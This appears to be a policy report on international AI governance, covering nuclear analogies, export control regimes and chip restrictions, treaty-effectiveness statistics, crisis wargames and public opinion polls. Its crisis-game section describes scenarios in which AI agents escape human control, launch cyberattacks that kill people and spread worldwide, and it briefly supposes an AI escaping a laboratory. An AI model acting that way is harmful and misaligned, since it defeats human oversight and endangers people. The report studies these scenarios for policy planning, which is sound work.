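Many proposals for AI borrow from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They fall into four groups by topic: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics usually object that the two technologies differ too much. Nuclear weapons are one kind of physical object that governments built, whereas AI is software with thousands of uses, and private companies lead its development.

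Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, makes bold proposals thinkable, and shows what is likely to fail. The literature often cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to lock in the American lead. The works Hatz reviewed conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that keeps it in second place, and this lesson holds even if chips are unlike uranium.

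The defence is reasonable, but Hatz's sample favours it. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so a scholar who thought the comparison worthless would rarely qualify. Lessons about what fails also depend on how well the comparison holds, because a policy that failed for nuclear weapons might work for AI if the two differ enough.

The reviewed works disagree about verification. Most stress that software is hard to observe. Baker, in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, argues that if governments focus on AI chips, the difficulties could fall to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Others reply that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that a trained model, once released, can be copied without AI chips. Hickey concludes from the INF Treaty that states should make permitted and forbidden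 systems easier to tell apart before they negotiate.

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that this is possible yet. The neutron test worked because trained people from both countries could take the same physical measurement and agree on what it meant. AI has no equivalent, because researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence about a model's likely behaviour that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz work at an American government laboratory with long experience of nuclear monitoring, so their pessimism about the tools deserves some weight. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that governments should begin with confidence-building measures like the hotline.

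In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and finds AI the harder case on most of them.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Motives for development | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic together |
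| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
| Verification | Chemical plants inspected, biology not | Materials observable | Software hard to observe, large-scale computing partly observable |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copying them |
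| Time available | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

The ratings are one person's judgement, as Dasdan says, and adding them up would be a mistake. Strategic value, motives, civilian use and substitutes all reflect AI's great value to the economy, so the comparison counts that value four times. Chemical and biological weapons share a column although inspection, the point that matters most here, differs between them. The last row compares the decades that treaties took with a guess about the future.

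The fact behind those four rows is still the strongest objection to copying arms control. Russia and the United States could scrap missiles without making their citizens poorer, but a government that gave up a capable AI model would lose something its hospitals, companies and armed forces all use. Comparing AI with missiles also means treating AI as a single thing to limit, whereas the treaties that worked limited something much narrower, such as missiles within a certain range. A promise to keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons would cost the economy nothing, though nobody has shown how to check that it is being kept.

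The agreements on accidents carry over best to AI, because they need no access to a rival's models and do not change who is ahead. But they worked at sea partly because both captains could see the same event. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may not notice for weeks, let alone know who sent it.

Arsenal limits apply less well to AI. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers because negotiators could count them. It did not limit warheads, which they had no way to count, and the superpowers went on to put more of them on each missile. They did not agree to let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles until a treaty signed in 1991. A limit on AI chips would face the same risk, since better software lets developers do more with the same hardware.

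## Case histories of technology control regimes

Unlike arms control treaties, which limit what rivals own, export control regimes limit what supplier countries sell. A rival may be one of the suppliers or a country they want to keep the goods from. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group alongside the United States, and it was also the main target of COCOM, a group of Western governments that kept advanced technology from communist countries.

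### How a regime works

As with the reactor sales of the 1970s, a country that refuses an order may simply lose it to a competitor. The founding rules of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), the broadest regime now in operation, deal with this problem of undercutting as follows:

1. Members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods.
2. Each member applies the lists through its own law. Exporters ask their own government for a licence, and that government alone decides.
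3. A government that refuses a sale to a non-member tells the other members.
4. Another member may still approve a sale that a partner has refused. It must then tell everyone, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

Members change the lists only by consensus, and their commitments are political, not legal, as the WTO notes. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, members report refusals for goods on the basic dual-use list twice a year, and for goods on a shorter "sensitive" list within 30 to 60 days.

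In the repeated game described earlier, notices like these let a state learn sooner that a partner has undercut it. But Wassenaar has no penalty for undercutting, so the seller risks little more than its partners' annoyance. If Germany refuses to sell a laser and the buyer turns to Italy, Italy may sell it and report the sale two months later. Under COCOM, Italy would have needed every other member's consent to sell a listed laser to the Soviet Union.

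### COCOM and the Toshiba case

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began in 1949 without a founding treaty and met in Paris. Its 17 final members were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology, and one member's objection could block a sale to a communist country.

The members of CoCom, the Western export control committee, agreed more on the Soviet threat than on how much trade to give up to contain it. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington gave way in November. The members also made it easier to sell to China in the 1980s, because China had become a counterweight to the Soviet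 Union.

The best-known violation of COCOM export controls involved submarine propellers. From 1982, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could shape a propeller along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler, permitted model. More precisely shaped propellers make less noise, and the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines by their noise.

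COCOM had no inspectors. It learned of Toshiba Machine's sale in December 1985, when a former employee of the trading company involved wrote to COCOM's chairman. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and let the matter drop until the United States produced more evidence. In 1988 a Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two managers suspended sentences. The US Congress responded much more harshly, shutting Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company out of the US market for three years. Japan lengthened the prison terms for illegal exports.

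The case shows that COCOM relied heavily on member governments to police companies whose exports those governments also wanted to promote. The threat of losing American customers did more to enforce the rules than the committee could. The military damage is harder to judge, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines were in use, and Norwegian police found that companies in several other member countries had made similar sales.

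COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's members wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to advanced technology, and in November 1993 they began negotiating a successor. COCOM ended in March 1994.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement is not directed at any particular country. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China. Members decide by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. Russia has used that veto to block additions to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

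The most recent examples concern the technology behind AI. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) explains that the regimes made few changes to their lists in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. On 23 May 2025 the EU's member states told the Commission that they had all agreed to control further items anyway. These included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records that it took effect on 15 November, the day after publication. This was almost a year after Wassenaar's 2024 plenary.

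Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that had already written their own control lists. The lists differed, so an exporter could send an item to an EU country that did not control it and ship it abroad from there. In most fields, the Commission has no power to act independently of the international regimes. To get around Russia's veto, it therefore based a common list on commitments that the member states had accepted "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", the regime that Russia was blocking.

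Russia has also held up Montenegro's application to join the regime, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members cannot easily expel Russia because it would have to agree. An analysis reported by WorldECR (2024) found that Russia values its seat partly as a way to ensure the regime is not "directed against it".

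The Wassenaar Arrangement still does routine work. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members revised the entries for lasers, cameras and seabed survey equipment, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. They also exchanged information on arms flows and on keeping weapons from terrorists, a danger that Russia and the West share. In September 2026 the EU again added to its control list both items the regimes had approved and items that only its own members had agreed on. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips among that year's additions. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the world's export control arrangements as under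 significant strain but notes that no one made a serious effort to dismantle them in 2025.

### The missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime lies between COCOM and Wassenaar in strictness. Seven Western countries founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members, including Russia. It is an informal understanding with no inspectors or penalties of its own. Under its strictest rule, members promise to refuse almost all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. A member that wants to make a sale another has refused is supposed to consult that member before approving it.

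Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime compete for the same customers. In 1991 the Soviet space agency agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to build them, after American and European companies had also offered engines. The United States objected that the technology could help India build long-range missiles and imposed sanctions in 1992. Indian critics suspected that Washington was protecting its own companies. In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell the engines without the technology in return for access to the market for launching American satellites and a role in the space station. Russia joined the regime in 1995. The regime's rules gave the United States grounds to object, but the two governments settled the dispute with a bilateral deal that compensated Russia for withholding the technology.

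The main weakness of the Missile Technology Control Regime has been sellers outside it. North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. China applied to join in 2004, but the members never admitted it because they doubted its export record. By the late 2010s Chinese companies were selling armed drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, while the regime's rules limited sales by American companies. The United States proposed looser rules for slower drones, could not get consensus, and began applying them on its own in July 2020.

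| | COCOM | Missile regime | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist countries | None named | None named |
| Russia | Target | Member since 1995 | Member |
| China | Target, with easier terms in the 1980s | Not admitted | Not a member |
| Selling what a partner has refused | Needs every member's consent | Consult the partner first | Allowed, with notice afterwards |

COCOM could be the strictest of these regimes because its members had a common adversary. Later regimes included Russia and had less control over each sale. The Missile Technology Control Regime has probably been more effective than the Wassenaar Arrangement because it covers a few products that almost all its members want to keep scarce.

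### Chips and the move to smaller groups

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It did not take the proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have vetoed it. American rules apply to many goods made abroad with American technology, but the United States still needed partners because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment.

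The Netherlands had already kept ASML's best machines from China since 2019. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to go further. Japan put 23 kinds of equipment under licence in July, and the Netherlands followed with its own rules in September. Neither government named China. The arrangement was quicker than Wassenaar and had far fewer members, but it gave the partners little say over later US controls. In October 2023, without Dutch agreement, the United States extended its controls to two older generations of machine that only ASML made. WorldECR reports that this led to more calls for a common European policy. American senators have since proposed bills that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

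Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy, using data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. A rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, it brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the main requirements:

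- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Existing data centres have 90 days to get one.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the monthly reports are filed.

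The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, rates about 15,800. If the rule simply adds up the chips' ratings, the limit is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of the leading developers.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. None of the five countries that now need licences belongs to Wassenaar, so none had a forum to negotiate the terms. Stan notes that the United States may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

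### Smuggling, substitution and China's AI

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain because researchers have to work from court cases, online advertisements and interviews with traders. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a US government timeline reported by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American agents then checked the company's sites with Singapore's police. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about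 servers sent on to Malaysia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China connected with Megaspeed's former head. No court has yet decided how many of those sales, if any, broke the law.

If the suspicions are right, the case looks a lot like Toshiba's, with false paperwork in a friendly country and years between the first sales and any penalty. Chips are also much easier to hide than a milling machine. Ordinary electronics get past export controls in even greater numbers. According to WorldECR, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in October 2025 that the weapons Russia used in a single night's attack contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, many from countries that had banned such sales.

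China has also tried to make the technology it cannot buy. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China without ASML's best machines. But some products that appear to be domestic substitutes contain foreign parts that the controls were meant to block. In 2024 a Canadian firm that takes chips apart found a Taiwanese-made component in a Huawei AI processor, four years after American rules had barred the manufacturer from supplying Huawei.

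In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but few orders followed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying so, because it supports the administration's policy. The weak demand could mean that Chinese chips are good enough, or that Beijing would rather accept worse chips for a while than depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. The second explanation seems more likely if Bessent is right about the gap. In that case the controls gave China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that will eventually make them useless, although China had set out to build one years before the 2022 controls.

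The controls appear to have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Not all of that gap comes from export controls, since American companies also spend far more. If the panel counted machines by location, the figure leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

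In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 was built on a model trained with about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 US export limits. Washington banned its sale to China in 2023. Critics of the controls cite R1 as proof that they fail. Supporters point out that the chips were legal when Nvidia sold them, and that DeepSeek's founder had said the chip ban, not money, was his company's main problem. Both readings are reasonable, because DeepSeek did a lot with limited hardware but nobody can know what it would have built with more.

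China has also copied the method. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and it later did the same for rare earths. On 24 July 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, including the arms maker Rheinmetall. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban also covers foreigners who pass on goods of Chinese origin, which gives it the same kind of reach as the American rules. The commerce ministry cited non-proliferation obligations, but its spokesperson called the step a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong.

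### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI equipment and rare earths among friendly countries. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Unlike export controls, which are meant to keep technology from a rival, Pax Silica is mainly meant to reduce its members' dependence on one.

Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Panama, joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, contrasted this approach with restrictions, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026).

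The funding so far is modest compared with the cost of a single advanced chip factory, which can reach $20 billion. The United States committed $50 million in June. Tanner and colleagues describe a call for proposals in July, with three grants expected of $1 million to $50 million each, funded by money Congress had set aside for chip supply chains. The main project is a digital platform called Pax Pass, which would record where chips and minerals come from and speed trusted shipments through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. In late 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, with a proposed fund of $250 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

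Critics complain that Pax Silica lacks a roadmap, and the record mostly supports them. It has principles, a growing membership and one pilot, but no agreed division of work among its members. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, asks how the governments will finance, carry out and monitor what they announced in San Francisco. The initiative is a year old, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group also began with a few countries and no treaty. But that group's founders soon agreed on which exports needed safeguards, and outsiders could check that rule against actual sales, whereas Pax Silica has no such rule.

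Some objections come from people in countries the group wants as members. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) repeats a Euronews report that French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but the fear of dependence has some basis. Singapore was among the first countries to sign the declaration, but in November 2026 the United States put Singapore on the list of places that need a licence for advanced chips.

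### A substitute for universal frameworks?

Small groups of suppliers can act faster than large regimes. Three governments control most of the machines needed to make advanced chips, so they can impose controls within months, while Wassenaar's 42 members need Russia's agreement. SIPRI finds that states increasingly create new controls alone or through alternative arrangements. Controls that keep a rival behind could also make AI development safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take fewer precautions when the race is close, so a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. The lead helps only if the country uses the time for precautions, which the chip rules do not require.

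Rivals can cooperate on shared dangers even when one maintains a control regime aimed at the other. The main objection to such regimes, that they give the target no reason to cooperate, is therefore wrong in its strongest form, which holds that they make cooperation impossible. COCOM operated throughout the years in which the Soviet Union donated smallpox vaccine, negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Moscow had its own reasons to do these things, and the Western embargo did not remove them. The agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI, reached in the week that the new chip rule appeared, is weaker evidence because it requires little of either side and nobody can verify it.

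A milder form of the objection is more convincing. The Soviet Union could help eradicate smallpox without using any technology on COCOM's export control lists, but verifying a limit on AI training might require governments to count the same chips that the United States withholds. If the Chinese government reported where its chips were, it would also show American officials which smugglers to pursue. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Meanwhile, China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

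Supplier groups also cannot address some shared dangers. Criminals can download an open-weight model without an export licence. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, a group that excludes China could not require China to give warning.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group helped with a shared danger because it rewarded buyers for admitting inspectors. The chip rules of November 2026, by contrast, depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer would face the same licence requirement whether it ran every available safety test or none.

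## Quantitative studies of treaties, crisis games and public opinion

Case histories cannot show how often rivals cooperate, so some researchers have compared many treaties statistically. Others have officials play out an imaginary AI crisis to see what they choose, and pollsters ask the public what it would accept.

### What 224 studies found

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but nobody had drawn together the research on whether they work until Steven Hoffman and colleagues did so in 2022. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian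 crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

Some treaties were followed by worse outcomes. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child went on to have more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, was associated with less child labour.

The result for security treaties matters most for AI, but it is easy to overinterpret. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that treaties in the weaker fields have either failed or had too little rigorous study. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, they also converted each one into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. Readers can use it to judge how confident to be that a treaty had an effect, but not how many weapons it prevented.

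Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the repeated game described earlier, where catching a cheat is useful only because punishment follows. But arms control treaties often rely on a punishment that isn't written into them. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, either side could answer cheating by building missiles again. A government has no similar answer when another country breaks a human rights treaty. Counting the penalties written into a treaty may therefore understate how well rivals can enforce an arms agreement.

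Treaties negotiated in economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated in UN agencies did not. Effects tended to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that bargaining by consensus weakens the terms. Governments may also take easier problems to small groups and leave the hard ones to the UN, in which case the size of the forum does not explain the weaker effects.

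The synthesis left out agreements between only two countries, such as the hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement and New START, so it cannot show whether a framework works better than a bilateral channel.

*Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines bilateral defence agreements, under which two countries hold joint exercises, trade arms or share secrets. Pairs that also had ties to many of the same third countries cooperated more, apparently because their policies had grown alike. If the same holds for AI, a deal between the United States and China would lack a source of support that deals between allies have. But most countries that sign defence agreements are on good terms, so the finding may not apply to rivals trying to avoid an accident.

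### The selection problem

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this proves little, because governments prefer treaties that require hardly more than they would have done anyway. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, for example, bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. No country is known to have broken it, but neither superpower much wanted to put weapons there. Downs and his colleagues called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would, and they expected deep agreements to need stronger enforcement.

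An invented example shows how selection can mislead a statistician. Suppose 100 states can join a treaty against nuclear weapons that has no effect. Eighty face no serious threat, and all of them join. The other twenty have dangerous neighbours, and half of them join.

| | States | Number that try to build the bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, joined | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Threatened, joined | 10 | 5 | 50% |
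| Threatened, stayed out | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Nine of the 90 members, or 10%, try to build the bomb, compared with half of the non-members. The treaty seems to have cut the risk by four-fifths, although it had no effect. Comparing only threatened states gives the right answer, since five in ten try whether or not they are members. If only two of the ten threatened members had tried, the treaty might have reduced the risk. Even then, those ten governments may have joined because they had already lost interest in the bomb, which an outside observer can rarely see.

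Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them. In that case, the signatories would have had bad records even without the treaty.

Correcting for selection does not always settle whether a treaty changes what states do. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a duty under Article VIII of its charter not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that states that accepted this duty restricted payments less. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference came from the kind of state that accepts, so the treaty screened states more than it constrained them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then paired accepting states with similar ones that had not accepted, and again found that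 accepting had an effect. The two sides differed mainly over how to correct for selection.

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019) compares cigarette consumption after governments adopted the tobacco treaty in 2003 with a forecast based on the earlier trend, rather than comparing members with outsiders. The worldwide trend did not change significantly, but smoking fell faster than forecast in rich countries and rose in poorer ones. This method cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. It also needs a long and fairly steady record from before the treaty, which AI does not have.

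One of the more hopeful findings in the 2022 synthesis is that treaties appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this to mean that negotiating and signing change how governments behave, but given the selection problem, it could equally mean that governments sign once they have decided to change.

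### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce weapons programmes?

According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which draws on a review by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, six of 13 quantitative studies linked the Non-Proliferation Treaty to less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu thought earlier researchers had not dealt properly with selection. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, then compared members with non-members of similar willingness. Members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held when they varied the analysis.

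This is the best statistical evidence in the treaty's favour, but a state can be generally willing to sign treaties and still want nuclear weapons. India had joined many other treaties when it refused this one, for reasons to do with China and Pakistan.

CSIS asks whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all, and there are good reasons for doubt. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and almost every country is now a member, so few non-members remain for comparison. The treaty also affects non-members, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group normally refuses to sell to countries that reject full inspection. If non-members are restrained too, comparing them with members understates the treaty's effect.

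Pressure from the superpowers creates the opposite error. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to give up its weapons programme. If a statistical model includes membership but not this pressure, its estimate of the treaty's effect will include restraint that American threats may have caused. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the treaty and superpower pressure depended on each other, nobody could separate their effects even with perfect data.

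Supporters of the treaty often point to its record. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. Selection explains part of this record too, since India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without ever joining, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

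All of these studies test whether the treaty restrained countries that had no nuclear weapons. The treaty did not cap the American and Soviet arsenals, which kept growing for years after 1970. Even a large effect on countries without nuclear weapons would be evidence that two rivals can use a framework to restrain others, but much weaker evidence that a framework can restrain the rivals themselves.

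### Crisis games

There are no statistics on how great powers behave when an AI system escapes human control, so researchers study the question through role-playing games. Intelligence Rising, one of the earliest, began in 2018 as free-form role-play and gained formal rules at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. Teams play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they race to build advanced AI.

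In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and other organisers reported on 43 games held over four years. Players often reached international agreements but often struggled to make them last. Theft of AI systems and unexpected crises could quickly change the course of a game. The organisers concluded that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

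These are the impressions of people who ran the games, so they don't reliably measure how often rivals cooperated. The people running a game also decide what follows from each move. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers competed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That announcement reflects what the designers believed about Beijing, so it is not evidence of what Beijing would do.

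RAND, an American research organisation, has run a larger series of two-hour exercises. Girven, one of its researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on the RAND scenario closest to a shared external threat. Across four runs, 50 players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first round, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

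In the first round, the players' views on China depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare for all three possibilities at once, because mobilising forces against China would wreck any attempt at close cooperation. Once the organisers had named the culprit, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also wished a private channel to Beijing on rogue AI had already existed.

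All four groups recommended cooperation, but nobody played China, so the players never had to persuade it to believe them or to cooperate. The organisers also told players the decisive fact, that no government was behind the attack. In a real attack, investigators might need months to establish this, and each side might doubt the other's evidence. Even in the game, players wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency.

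Agreement disappears when the danger is less clear. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has built AGI first and asks for government support. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up at home. Players' choices depended largely on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage, as Powell's theory of relative gains would predict.

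RAND's European exercises support the case for preparing early. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments needed to cooperate on cross-border risks but negotiated too slowly once the crisis had begun. Governments also depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues recommend multilateral arrangements that governments can activate quickly. The inference is sensible, although players tend to ask for many things after a simulated disaster. In Robot Insurgency, players also wanted electromagnetic weapons, backup systems for food and finance, and a better understanding of the AI's psychology.

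A better test would run the same scenario with and without a framework. RAND could do this, since it already repeats its scenarios. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus ten times, with 119 participants. If half the groups in such a series had a working channel to Beijing, comparing them with the other half would give some evidence of the channel's effect. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changed conditions, such as letting players quickly find out who is behind the attack.

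It would help even more if Chinese players took the Chinese side. American and Chinese experts already meet in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has kept it going through tense periods. Such a dialogue lets each side test ideas, but nobody has to make decisions under time pressure. A joint exercise would require that, although participants close to either government would have good reason not to reveal how that government would really act.

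### What the public would accept

American polls show wide support both for caution about AI and for staying ahead of other countries. Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults in the spring of 2025. Given a choice, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

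A poll of 2,000 American adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute that autumn found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so its poll's wording deserves more suspicion than Gallup's.

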